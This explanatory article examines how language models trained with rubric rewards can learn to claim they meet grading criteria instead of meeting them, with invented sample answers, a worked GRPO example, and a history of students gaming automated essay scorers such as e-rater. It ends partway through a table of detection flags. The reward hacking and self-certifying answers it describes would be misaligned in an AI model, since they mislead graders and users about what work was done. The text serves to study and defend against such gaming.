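# When AI outputs name the grading criteria instead of meeting them

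## Rubric rewards and the difference between claiming and doing

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, on tasks that have no single correct answer, such as giving health advice, explaining a scientific result or writing a report. A second language model grades each answer against a written list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method extends an earlier one for mathematics and programming, where a script can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to medical and scientific questions, which no such script can grade. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and other large models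 now appear to train with rubric-like criteria, though they document the practice only in part.

The grader usually has only the text of the answer to judge by. If a criterion calls for a derivation, the answer can contain one, but it can also contain the sentence "The derivation above is complete", with or without a derivation above it. A compliance claim is a statement in an answer that the answer meets a criterion, as distinct from the content that would meet it. If the grader accepts the claim as proof, the model earns the points without doing the work, and training on those points may teach it to claim that it has met criteria instead of meeting them. Whether this happens, and how badly, is an empirical question that depends on how text is converted into a reward.

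### From an answer to a reward

A rubric here is a list of weighted criteria for grading one answer to one prompt. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Other rubrics are written by language models. Gunjal and colleagues had a model draft 7 to 20 items for each prompt from a reference answer and label each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *OPD Before RL* (Xinpeng Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a rubric for the question "How does the pH of water depend on temperature?" An answer earns ten points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7, nine for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, and four for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement.

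Researchers call the grading model an LLM judge, LLM being short for "large language model". It receives the prompt, the answer and the numbered criteria, and returns a yes or a no for each criterion. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer has earned:

R = Σ w·g / Σ w

Here w is the weight of a criterion, g is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not, and both sums run over all the criteria. If the three items on pH made up the whole rubric and the judge marked only the ten-point and four-point items as met, the answer would receive 14/23, or about 0.61. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

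The formula assumes positive weights, but some rubrics also subtract points. One HealthBench rubric, for a question about neck pain, takes five points from an answer that doesn't advise getting professional help if the symptoms worsen. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues subtract such points and divide by the positive weights alone, so a bad answer can score below zero. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead give credit for each pitfall the answer avoids, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall grade from 1 to 10, instead of summing points. This removes the need to tune weights but makes the grade harder to trace to particular criteria.

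In every version, the quality of the answer affects the reward only through the judge's verdicts, so the reward is a proxy. Training pushes a model to pass the rubric as this particular judge applies it, which can differ from achieving the rubric's aim. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways it can arise in rubric training. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, and compliance claims belong in this category. Or the rubric may leave out something important, so that an answer can meet every criterion and still be poor.

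How hard those errors are to avoid depends on the criterion. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) separates mechanical criteria from semantic ones. A program can check mechanical criteria, such as a word count, a forbidden term or a required format, from the text alone. Semantic criteria, such as relevance and quality of reasoning, have to be judged by reading. Liu and Wang gave their judge a Python interpreter for the mechanical criteria. A judge without tools has to assess both kinds by reading, so it has no separate word count to check against a claim like "This answer is over 2,000 words long". The judge in Xinpeng Wang and colleagues' training runs also gave its verdicts without explanation, so it never had to cite the passage that persuaded it.

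### From a reward to a changed model

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and training changes the probabilities of the tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example answers from people or a stronger model and adjust the model so that each next token in the examples becomes more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares several training methods and, for fine-tuning, gives every example a weight of 1 instead of weighting it by a grade. The model learns from everything in the examples, including any remarks about their own quality.

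Developers commonly fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, for instance, showed a stronger model the rubric and told it to maximize the score, then trained a smaller model on its answers without showing the smaller model the rubric. They suggest that such answers may contain claims to meet the rubric alongside real content, and that the smaller model may still make such claims when reinforcement learning starts.

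In reinforcement learning the model under training, known as the policy, writes the answers itself. A popular algorithm for rubric rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, 8 in the experiments of Xinpeng Wang and colleagues and 16 in those of Gunjal and colleagues. The judge scores them all. The algorithm then works out the advantage of each answer, which is the distance of its reward r from the mean of the group, in units of the group's standard deviation:

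A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then repeats the procedure with other prompts. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as comparing several answers to a single question and making the model more like the good ones. Some versions skip the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the push on each answer but not its direction. Other terms in the algorithm limit how far the policy can move in one update and how far it can drift from its starting point, whether the habits it is learning are good or bad.

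Three features of this procedure matter for compliance claims. First, the standard is relative, so a weak answer is reinforced when the other answers in its group score lower. Second, the policy learns only from text it produces, so a claim it never writes cannot be rewarded. Third, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If an answer with one sound paragraph and one empty boast scores above the mean, both become more likely. Training can separate text that raises the score from text that merely appears alongside it only over many prompts.

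### What counts as a compliance claim

After models in some of their runs began to claim credit for content they had not supplied, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues defined this behavior in the instructions for a stricter judge, which also had to quote the text that supported its verdicts. The definition covers "observable response text that seeks rubric credit without supplying the requested substance" and lists five types. The examples in the table are invented answers to the question "How does soap remove grease?" The rubric, also invented, gives 10 points for explaining that one end of a soap molecule attracts water and the other attracts grease, 5 points for describing how the soap encloses the grease in droplets that rinse away, and 5 points for mentioning that soap works poorly in hard water.

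| Shortcut | What the text does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing the evaluator | Mentions the rubric, the grader or the score | "This response satisfies every item in the rubric." |
| Unsupported self-certification | Declares the answer correct, complete, organized or long enough | "The chemistry is explained thoroughly and accurately." |
| Answer plan never carried out | Lists what an answer should contain and stops there | "Explain the two ends of the molecule. Discuss hard water." |
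| Copied criterion language or keywords | Repeats the terms of a criterion without the explanation it calls for | "Key factors are the water end, the grease end, droplets and hard water." |
| Padding | Repeats text so that the answer seems to cover more | The sentence "Soap is very effective on grease" in four wordings |

Self-certification is the clearest case. A plan or a string of keywords makes no explicit claim, but it also names the content instead of providing it. Padding fits least well because it may not refer to any criterion, though like the others it gives the appearance of coverage. Shan and Shao call much the same behaviour "surface pattern matching" and give the example of a model that writes "I have ensured safety" without doing any of the reasoning that safety would require.

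To tell harmful cases from harmless ones, a reader can delete the suspect sentence and check whether the rest of the answer still meets the criterion. If it does, the sentence only took a moment of the reader's time.

A heading such as "How the molecule works" passes if paragraphs on the molecule follow it, because it only helps the reader find them. With nothing beneath it, the heading announces an explanation that the answer never gives. A summary also passes if the answer contains the work it summarizes. Often the summary restates some of the content, and so counts as content itself. For example, "In short, soap holds grease at one end and water at the other" would earn the ten points even if it stood alone, while "In short, this answer has explained the molecule" would not.

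An outline at the start of a long answer can match an abandoned plan word for word. They differ only in what follows, so a search for typical phrases can flag possible cases but cannot confirm them. Commands are ambiguous in the same way. "Limit your texting time" is a proper answer to someone who asked how to relieve a sore neck. But in one answer that Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reproduce, a user asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, and the model wrote "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs" without discussing them.

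The hardest case is an honest statement of method, such as "I checked that the units agree on both sides." This sentence meets a criterion that requires the answer to state how the result was checked. But if the criterion requires the answer to verify the units, the reader needs to see the verification, or enough of it to follow. A model could write the sentence whether or not it had checked, and a judge who sees only the answer can't tell which happened. A compliance claim can therefore be true and still be worthless as evidence, because the text shows nothing to support it.

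An ordinary mistake is different from a false claim of compliance. An answer that says both ends of the soap molecule attract grease gives an explanation, but a wrong one. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) illustrates this distinction with an answer that gives the wrong sample size for a study. The answer covers the requested information but fails a criterion that requires the right number. A judge who passes it has misread its content, while passing a compliance claim means giving credit for content that is absent.

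Judges can also credit missing content when the answer does not claim to include it. Fan and Yoon use "Vacuous Credit" for the broader error of giving a high score on a criterion when the answer leaves out the information or action it requires. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often follow-up visits should be and whether that varies by location. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions and never claims to have asked, yet the judge marks the criterion as met. Such cases are evidence of a weakness that compliance claims could exploit, but they do not by themselves show that claims exploit it.

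Some criteria are so undemanding that a stock sentence meets them. Shan and Shao mention a rubric item satisfied by advice to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. A model that appends this advice to every answer has done what the item requires, so the rubric is at fault. Most real answers meet some criteria in substance and others only in name. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues told their stricter judge to keep the credit for the genuine parts, so that one boastful sentence would not ruin a good answer's score.

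### One wrong verdict among four answers

The invented soap question shows how a single claim can redirect an update. Suppose the policy writes four answers. Answer A explains only the two ends of the molecule. Answer B describes the droplets and mentions hard water. Answer C describes only the droplets. Answer D mentions only hard water, but ends with the sentence "This answer fully explains the structure of soap molecules and how they carry grease away." The judge accepts that claim and marks all three criteria as met.

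| Answer | Points its content earns | Deserved reward | Advantage with a correct judge | Reward received | Advantage received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | +1.00 | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| B | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | +1.00 | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| C | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.15 |
| D, with the claim | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | −1.00 | 1.00 | +1.61 |

With a correct judge, the mean reward would be 0.375, and the update would favour A and B. Crediting the claim raises the mean to 0.5625. Only D is now above the mean, so training reinforces only D. The update makes A and B less likely even though the judge graded both correctly. Fan and Yoon describe the same mechanism when they note that correcting one erroneous award can flip the sign of an answer's advantage.

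D can have a higher expected reward than the better answers even if the judge doesn't accept its claim every time. If the judge wrongly accepts the claim with probability p and otherwise grades D correctly, D's expected reward is 0.25 + 0.75p, which exceeds the better answers' 0.5 when p is greater than one third. D also has a higher expected reward than the same answer without its last sentence at any p above zero, because the formula doesn't penalize a claim that the judge rejects.

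Including a thorough answer in the group does not fix the problem. If a fifth answer, E, meets all three criteria in substance and deserves its 1.0, the mean becomes 0.65, and D and E both receive an advantage of +1.17. Training then reinforces the claim and the real explanation equally, because the reward no longer distinguishes them. If the habit spreads until every answer in a group contains the claim and scores 1.0, every score equals the mean, and the rubric stops pushing training in any direction, including back towards content. Other parts of the reward may still separate the answers, but a common one is a penalty on excessive length, which is unlikely to favour the fuller explanation.

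### What the evidence has to establish

The example assumes its conclusion because it stipulates a judge that is easily fooled and a policy that writes the sentence needed to fool it. The worry holds in practice only if three things are true, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

For an answer to earn reward by claiming to meet a criterion, the judge must give credit for the claim itself. Showing that judges do this requires comparing scores for the same answer with and without the claim. High scores for boastful answers prove little on their own, because those answers may also differ from modest ones in length, style or actual quality.

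A judge that rewards answers for claiming to meet the criteria will make those claims more common only if the model produces them during training and the reward reinforces them. The model may never produce an answer that exploits the judge's weakness, or exploiting it may earn less reward than improving the answer. Evidence of reinforcement has to come from training runs in which the claims become more frequent as the reward rises. It also has to distinguish reinforcement from imitation, since a model that learned to make such claims from its fine-tuning examples would make them before the judge had scored any answers.

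Claims of meeting the rubric do damage when they displace content, or when training stops improving content because the claims already earn full marks. A policy could also learn to end every good answer with a line of self-praise, which would be tiresome but nearly harmless. Detecting the damage requires grading the answers again with the claims discounted. In most studies the second grader is another language model, often a stronger one. Its verdicts are a better reference than the training judge's, but they are not ground truth.

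## How essay scorers were gamed with length, keywords and stock phrases

Test takers had reason to fool automated graders decades before anyone trained a language model against a rubric. An automated essay scorer is software that predicts the score a human rater would give an essay. Testing companies built these programs because human rating is slow and expensive, and critics soon began writing essays to see what the programs would accept. Their results show how a grader can reward the signs of good writing instead of good writing itself. They are less useful for understanding training, because a student writes a few essays and does not adjust to thousands of scores as a model does.

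### Scoring by proxy

Ellis Batten Page created the first essay scorer, Project Essay Grade, in the 1960s. A computer of that time could not tell whether a word suited its context, so Page looked for things it could count. As Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, recounts, Page called the quality of real interest a "trin", for intrinsic variable, and its countable stand-in a "prox", for approximation. The prox for good diction was the proportion of words that did not appear on a list of common words. Other proxes included the number of paragraphs, the average length of a sentence and whether the essay had a title. These three had almost no relation to human ratings on their own, with correlations of .04 to .06 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Page's program combined many such features in a weighted sum:

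S = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here S is the predicted score, each x is a feature and each b is a weight. Multiple regression finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to the scores human raters gave a set of sample essays. The program then uses those weights to score new essays.

E-rater, which belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), kept this basic form. ETS is the company behind the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, and the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) date its first use to 1999 and describe a second version with a small set of features. According to ETS's collection of research on the GRE, the features cover grammar, usage, spelling, style, vocabulary, organization and development. "Organization" is the number of discourse elements in the essay, which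 Perelman equates with its paragraphs, and "development" is their average length. Rare words and long words raise the vocabulary score. Two more features concern the topic and compare the essay's words with those in high-scoring and low-scoring essays on the same question.

These topic features contributed little. GRE candidates wrote one essay giving their opinion on an issue and another analyzing someone else's argument. On the issue essays, e-rater's scores correlated .79 with a human rater's when ETS left out the topic features and .80 when it included them. Two human raters' scores correlated only .74. On the argument essays, the topic features raised e-rater's correlation with a human rater from .76 to .79, the same as between two human raters. A program that took little account of an essay's topic could therefore predict a rater's score as well as a second rater could, or better. Perelman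 notes in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that supporters of essay scoring first based their case on this kind of agreement, and that it turned out not to be enough.

### What happens when writers aim at the proxy

The features predict quality among people who are trying to write well. A student with more to say usually writes more paragraphs, so regression gives weight to the number of paragraphs. But that weight does not show what score the essay would deserve if the same student added empty paragraphs. Perelman compares a proxy to a home library, which suggests a well-read owner even though interior decorators also buy books by the foot.

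Padding can quickly make length a poor proxy for essay quality. Suppose quality accounts for half the variance in length among honest writers, and personal habit for the other half. The correlation between length and quality is then √(1/2), or .71. Now suppose writers learn that longer essays score higher, and they pad theirs by widely differing amounts, regardless of quality. If padding adds six times as much variance as quality does, quality's share falls from one half to one eighth, and the correlation falls to √(1/8), or .35. If the weakest writers pad the most, the correlation falls further and can turn negative. The scorer still gives length the weight it had for honest essays, so padding raises the score as much as honest length does.

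### Essays written to fool the machine

For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), ETS itself invited writing experts to trick e-rater into scoring essays too high or too low. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of e-rater's methods, including the cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE questions, the researchers asked them to write one essay that e-rater would overrate and one that it would underrate, and to explain why. Two trained raters, who did not know what each writer intended, scored the 63 essays on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6. The table compares e-rater's score with the average of the two raters' scores, leaving out nine essays for which the writers made no prediction.

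| | Writer expected e-rater to overrate the essay | Writer expected e-rater to underrate the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 30 | 24 |
| Prediction correct | 26 (87%) | 10 (42%) |
| Gap of two points or more | 8 | 3 |
| Gap of one to one and a half points | 12 | 3 |
| Gap of half a point | 6 | 4 |

Writers found it much easier to inflate a score than to depress one. Three of the inflated essays scored at least three points too high, more than half the scale's range. The most inflated scores came from repetition. Some writers pasted in the same paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph but reworded the first sentence, added a few key words and reordered the remaining sentences. The scorer also didn't penalize faulty logic, rambling or missing the point if the essay had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

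*Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the US National Council of Teachers of English, describes essays that received a 6 from e-rater but very low scores from people. Some of them used key phrases from the question but merely agreed with it, when the task was to analyze it. This is similar to the copied criterion language that turns up in rubric training. Writers also tried to get unfairly low scores, using tricks such as subtle transitions between ideas and frequent literary allusions, but 14 of these 24 attempts failed.

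In an earlier ETS study, about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays at test centers, with nobody trying to fool e-rater. E-rater came within one point of a human rater on 93% of the essays, and pairs of human raters came within one point of each other on 99%. On the trick essays, agreement fell to 92% between humans and to about 65% between e-rater and a human. The two human raters' scores still correlated .82 with each other, but e-rater's correlated only .42 with the first rater's and .37 with the second's. Because the trick essays came from a few well-informed writers, these results show how much a knowledgeable person can mislead a scorer, but not how many ordinary candidates try.

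Perelman, who directed writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further and used essays with no meaning at all. In 2014 he and three undergraduates wrote the BABEL Generator, a program that takes one to three keywords and produces a gibberish essay around them. They modeled it mainly on the published features of e-rater and finished it in four weeks, meeting once a week. Its essays received high scores from all four scoring engines they could access. Pearson had refused to give Perelman access to its own engine in 2012.

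Perelman got access to e-rater by paying to use ETS's GRE practice website, where he submitted 19 pairs of BABEL essays. All 38 essays scored between 4 and 6, and 16 received the top score. One top-scoring essay contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Length seems to have helped a great deal. BABEL normally produced about 500 words, so Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together to approach the site's limit of 1,000. Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words.

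No student can run BABEL in an examination room, and ETS researchers found in 2014 that substituting longer and rarer words raised scores only modestly. Perelman replies that they replaced just 5% of the words in each essay, and that a student can memorize rare words and learn to pad sentences without software. This is plausible for a coached student whose essay makes some sense, but the BABEL essays don't test it, because few people could write essays with so much length, rare vocabulary and complex sentence structure in half an hour. They do show that e-rater could give a 6 to a meaningless essay. A later version flagged BABEL essays as suspect, but by Perelman's account it still gave them 3s and 4s on two GRE-like tasks and almost all 5s on a TOEFL-like task.

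### Shell language

Compliance claims resemble what ETS researchers call shell language more closely than they resemble gibberish or repeated paragraphs. Shell language consists of phrases that organize an argument. *Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse* (Madnani, Heilman and colleagues, 2012) calls the argument's claims and evidence the "meat". A writer can use shell language to state a position, restate or judge an opponent's position, or introduce evidence.

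Their main example comes from an essay that rebuts an argument that grizzly bears once lived in Labrador, in eastern Canada. The table pairs phrases from that essay with the content that goes with each.

| Phrase in the essay | What the phrase announces | Content that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| "The argument states that" | A summary of the opponent's claim | Grizzly bears probably lived in Labrador |
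| "there are some logical mistakes in it" | A finding that the argument is flawed | None in that sentence |
| "There is a possibility that" | A counterargument | The animals may have been a third kind of bear, neither black nor grizzly |
| "the conclusion of this argument is not reasonable" | A final verdict | The explorers' accounts and the research are "not convincing enough" |

The second phrase comes closest to a compliance claim. GRE argument essays have to evaluate the logic of an argument, and this phrase declares that the argument has logical mistakes without identifying one. It does no harm in the grizzly essay, which also raises a possible third kind of bear and observes that the explorers wrote more than a century ago. But if a student kept only the stock phrases, the essay would say that the argument looks reasonable at first glance, contains logical mistakes, and therefore has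 an unreasonable conclusion. A student could memorize those sentences before seeing the question and use them equally well in an essay about bus fares or hospital budgets.

Madnani and colleagues used this portability to find shell automatically. They collected sequences of up to nine words that recurred in essays on at least half of 57 questions, and used them to write 25 search patterns. One pattern matches both "I totally agree with the author" and "I will strongly disagree with the speaker". They combined the patterns with a statistical model that considered how common each word was in essays and in ordinary English. They measured success with F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the shell and marks little else. The combined system scored .61 against one expert's markings of 50 essays, and a second person, trained with written guidelines, scored .74. Even people who know what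 to look for disagree about where an announcement stops and content begins, which is a problem for any grader that has to credit only the content.

Unlike compliance claims, shell language addresses a reader and rarely mentions the grader or the scoring criteria. Most of it serves a legitimate purpose, so its presence in an essay is weak evidence of an attempt to deceive. The more important question is whether it raises the score.

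Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, examined whether shell language affected GRE essay scores. They ran a shell detector over more than 200,000 essays, used its results to select some for rescoring, and compared the new scores with the originals. They found no evidence of an effect on the original scores. The rescored essays got lower marks the second time, but the researchers attributed this to general leniency in the original scoring. Because human raters helped score the GRE, this result is better evidence about trained readers than about e-rater working alone.

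When used alone, however, e-rater scored candidates in mainland China higher than human raters did. On 4,005 issue essays written there in 2009 and 2010, e-rater's average score was 3.41 and the human average was 2.96. On 672 essays from Taiwan, the averages were almost the same, 2.73 and 2.76. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools on the mainland taught students to memorize long passages of generic, grammatical text, which people would mark down as partly off topic and e-rater would not. They also found a smaller gap on argument essays, where memorized text is harder to fit in. Perelman's explanation is that e-rater misses many mistakes with "a" and "the" and so overrates native speakers of Mandarin. That may contribute, but Mandarin is also widely spoken in Taiwan, where there was no such gap, so the coaching explanation fits the numbers better.

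Even so, the comparison can't separate the effect of shell from that of length. The mainland essays were longer than average and scored higher on organization, although they contained more language errors, and ETS's review of the largest discrepancies concluded that e-rater overvalued length. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, also asked raters how they handled memorized phrases. The raters said they were trained to treat shell neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it, according to passages reproduced in *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four* on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources. Some thought that candidates could use shell cleverly to give an essay structure. E-rater had no equivalent training, and the report concluded only that e-rater "may be overscoring" essays with a lot of shell.

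### The human rater beside the machine

ETS never denied that people could fool e-rater, but it answered that a person also read every GRE essay. Powers and colleagues limited their warning to testing programs that score essays with e-rater alone. ETS instead had a human rater score each essay and used e-rater as a check. If the two scores differed by too much, a second person read the essay, and the final score came from the human raters alone. Fooling e-rater with repeated paragraphs would therefore only have led a second person to read the essay. Ramineni and Williamson report that this use of e-rater kept the differences between groups of candidates from harming anyone's score.

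The software also helped in this role. ETS studied 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice, and measured how well different ways of scoring one test predicted the human raters' score on the other. A single rater per essay came within half a point for 72.9% of candidates, a rater with e-rater as a check for 75.5%, and two raters for 76.6%. Averaging one rater's score with e-rater's did best, at 77.7%. A scorer can be useful for ordinary writers like these, most of whom presumably wrote to impress a reader, and still be easy to game.

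How much protection the human rater gives depends on how the two scores are combined. By 2020, according to Perelman, ETS's website told GRE candidates that their final score was the average of the human score and e-rater's if the two closely agreed. Under that rule, an inflated machine score that stays within the permitted gap raises the final score by half the inflation. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) mentions public schools in Ohio that used automatic scoring with no human involvement, so the defense ETS offered did not apply there. It rarely applies to rubric-based reinforcement learning either, because usually no person reads the answers.

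### Neural scorers in 2020 and 2021

By then researchers had largely replaced hand-picked features with neural networks, which learn their own features from scored essays. In principle such a scorer could detect coherence and meaning. Several teams tested whether it did, using a public collection of American high-school essays on eight questions.

Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, altered up to a quarter of an essay's length and gave the results to five scoring programs, four of them neural. They added song lyrics, excerpts from speeches, Wikipedia sentences on unrelated subjects and plain falsehoods, or repeated and deleted parts of the text. Two hundred human raters took off 3 to 4 points on a ten-point scale. The programs took off at most about 2 points, added 1 for some alterations, and on average raised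 scores when unrelated material was added. The raters started from the original essay's score, which probably made them harsher, but that can't explain why the programs raised scores.

Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) used a technique called integrated gradients in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* to find out what the programs were responding to. The technique starts from an empty essay, moves step by step towards the real one, and adds up how much each word changes the predicted score. This divides the essay's score among its words, giving each a positive or negative share. The team then rebuilt each essay from only the words with the largest shares.

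One scorer, SkipFlow, came within one point of its original score when it received 31% of an essay's words. Another, based on a memory network, needed about 51%. The order of the words made little difference, so the researchers called the result "word-soup" scoring. SkipFlow's designers built it to capture coherence, but in a sample essay it gave no weight to anything after the first 30% of the text. Adding false statements such as "the world is flat" raised scores. Rare words tended to lower them, the reverse of what Perelman had reported for e-rater, so a trick that works on one scorer can backfire on another even if both respond to something other than meaning.

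Singla and colleagues found that the same scorers were both overstable, giving nearly the same score after large changes to an essay, and oversensitive, giving a very different score after a tiny change. The team could delete 40% of the words from essays scored by the memory network and change the score by less than 1%. But adding three well-chosen words to a 350-word essay could shift the predicted score by 50%. Those words had appeared often in training essays with a particular score, so the program associated them with that score wherever they occurred.

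The two faults help explain why a keyword can affect a score more than a paragraph does. If a few words determine the score, removing the explanation around them barely lowers it, while inserting the right word raises it a lot. Such a scorer can still do well on the usual measure, quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human raters, penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. SkipFlow and the memory network scored .76 and .78 on it. Kabra and colleagues argue that developers should also report tests with altered essays.

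### Essay graders built on language models

Results from older essay scorers do not carry over directly to current language models, because these models can follow an argument. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a grader that their company, Acuity Insights, had built with GPT-5 models. It scores short written answers about how a student would handle a difficult situation, such as a quarrel between two leaders of a group project. The language models look for particular behaviors, such as ways of resolving the conflict. A regression then converts what they find into a score from 1 to 5, using a weighted sum as older scorers did.

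Walsh and Ivan added text to the end of 545 real answers and scored them again. The table gives the effect size as Cohen's d, which expresses a change in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small.

| Text added to the answer | Mean score (3.11 before) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill under assessment, such as collaboration | 3.09 | −0.01 |
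| A restatement of the situation | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful, non-judgmental approach | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Repetition, the most effective trick against e-rater in 2001, now lowered the score. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier neural scorer, which gave duplicated answers an extra 0.93 points on average on a scale of 1 to 6. Their own grader evidently responded to content in a way that the older programs did not. It also heavily penalized answers that the researchers paired with the wrong question, and it hardly reacted to spelling mistakes until about a third of the characters were wrong.

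The stock sentence was the only addition that helped. It raised the average score by 0.17 points and narrowed the spread of scores from 1.17 to 1.02, which is consistent with weak answers gaining more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan note that test takers often memorize such sentences. They also count the sentence as meaningful, since an intention to be respectful is part of an answer about how to treat people. Yet it describes good conduct in general and proposes nothing for the specific situation, so it is a borderline case between content and shell. Adding one sentence had a very small effect, and the experiment did not test several together.

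The added sentence "This question is designed to assess collaboration" names the skill without claiming that the answer demonstrates it. The null result therefore doesn't show how the grader would have responded to "This answer demonstrates strong collaboration". Walsh and Ivan also chose each addition in advance and used it on every answer, rather than searching for the wording that would raise scores most. Singla and colleagues found their damaging three-word additions by searching for them. Reinforcement learning is also a search, for whatever scores well.

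## How essay scorers were hardened

Testing companies responded to these tricks by building detectors that recognize suspicious essays and keep the machine's score from counting, and by trying to change the scorers so that the tricks would stop working. Most of the defenses in use are detectors, which were easier to build. But even a detector that works perfectly against the trick it was designed for doesn't make the scorer any more sensitive to meaning.

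### Measuring the weakness

Developers first need to know which tricks work on their scorer. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, argued that they should find out before launching it, and proposed a method that simulates cheating. Researchers score a set of real answers, alter every answer as a cheating student might, and score them again. The scorer's susceptibility is the average rise:

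Γ = (1/N) Σ [Score(s(Rᵢ)) − Score(Rᵢ)]

Here N is the number of answers, Rᵢ is one of them, and s(Rᵢ) is the same answer after the alteration. Each answer is compared with its own altered version, so differences in ability between students don't affect the result. If the alteration adds no content, Γ should be zero or less.

In *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, an ETS patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019) describe a test of three scorers on ten questions. They repeated each answer up to two extra times, added up to 30 words from the question, and added up to 30 academic words, alone and in combination, which made 54 versions of each answer, including the original. On four of the ten questions, the most effective combination raised one scorer's marks by more than a point on average. Two extra copies of the answer raised that scorer's marks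 by only 0.18 points on average, so testing repetition alone would have badly understated how much its marks could be inflated.

*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes an ETS experiment that replaced words in essays with longer, rarer synonyms. 80 to 90% of e-rater's scores stayed the same. The paper also cites Higgins and Heilman's warning that nobody can judge a scorer's susceptibility to gaming from its design alone.

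The method can only find tricks that someone has thought of. A low Γ doesn't prove that a scorer responds to substance, since a program unaffected by twenty added keywords might also be unaffected by a missing argument.

### Flags for unusual essays

The easiest remedy for a known weakness is to flag answers that may exploit it. For a scorer that rewards length, the patent suggests flagging any answer more than four standard deviations longer than average. ETS uses flags called advisories to mark e-rater's scores as unreliable. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that e-rater scored essays with repeated paragraphs too high in the 2001 challenge study, so later versions flagged repetition and sent such essays to human raters. Perelman lists other advisories for essays that are off topic, too short or too long, that restate the question, or that have a structure the software can't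 parse.

Most of these flags rely on surface measurements, as the scores do. Vantage's scorer also gave high marks to gibberish from the BABEL Generator, and the company's *Nonscorable Essays (n/a)* (2025) lists similar flags. Its software flags an essay as off topic if it has too few keywords related to the question, according to Vantage's *Types of Flagged Essays in the Portfolio with Samples and Solutions* (2026). That would identify an essay on the wrong subject, but a student could avoid the flag by listing the right keywords.

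Cahill and colleagues ran more than 100,000 BABEL essays through e-rater, and its existing advisories flagged none of them. One BABEL essay did receive a zero on ETS's practice website, but its length may have been the reason. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* reproduces the accompanying notice, which warned that the essay was too long to score accurately.

Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, checked whether e-rater's flags identified essays that e-rater was likely to score differently from human raters. Some flags did so more consistently than others.

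Texas has published more detail. In spring 2024 the state used software from Cambium Assessment to score 9.7 million written answers on its school reading and language tests, including 3.2 million essays. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes nine flags. Six gave an answer an automatic zero, and three sent it to an expert rater. The table covers five that applied to essays, with ranges across grades 3 to 10.

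| Flag | What sets it off | Consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough text | Eight words or fewer | Automatic zero | 3.0% to 9.6% of essays |
| Copied prompt | 80% of the essay matches the reading passage, question or directions | Automatic zero | 2.9% to 6.1% of essays |
| Duplicate text | The essay is mostly the same text copied repeatedly | Automatic zero | 0.0% of essays, after rounding |
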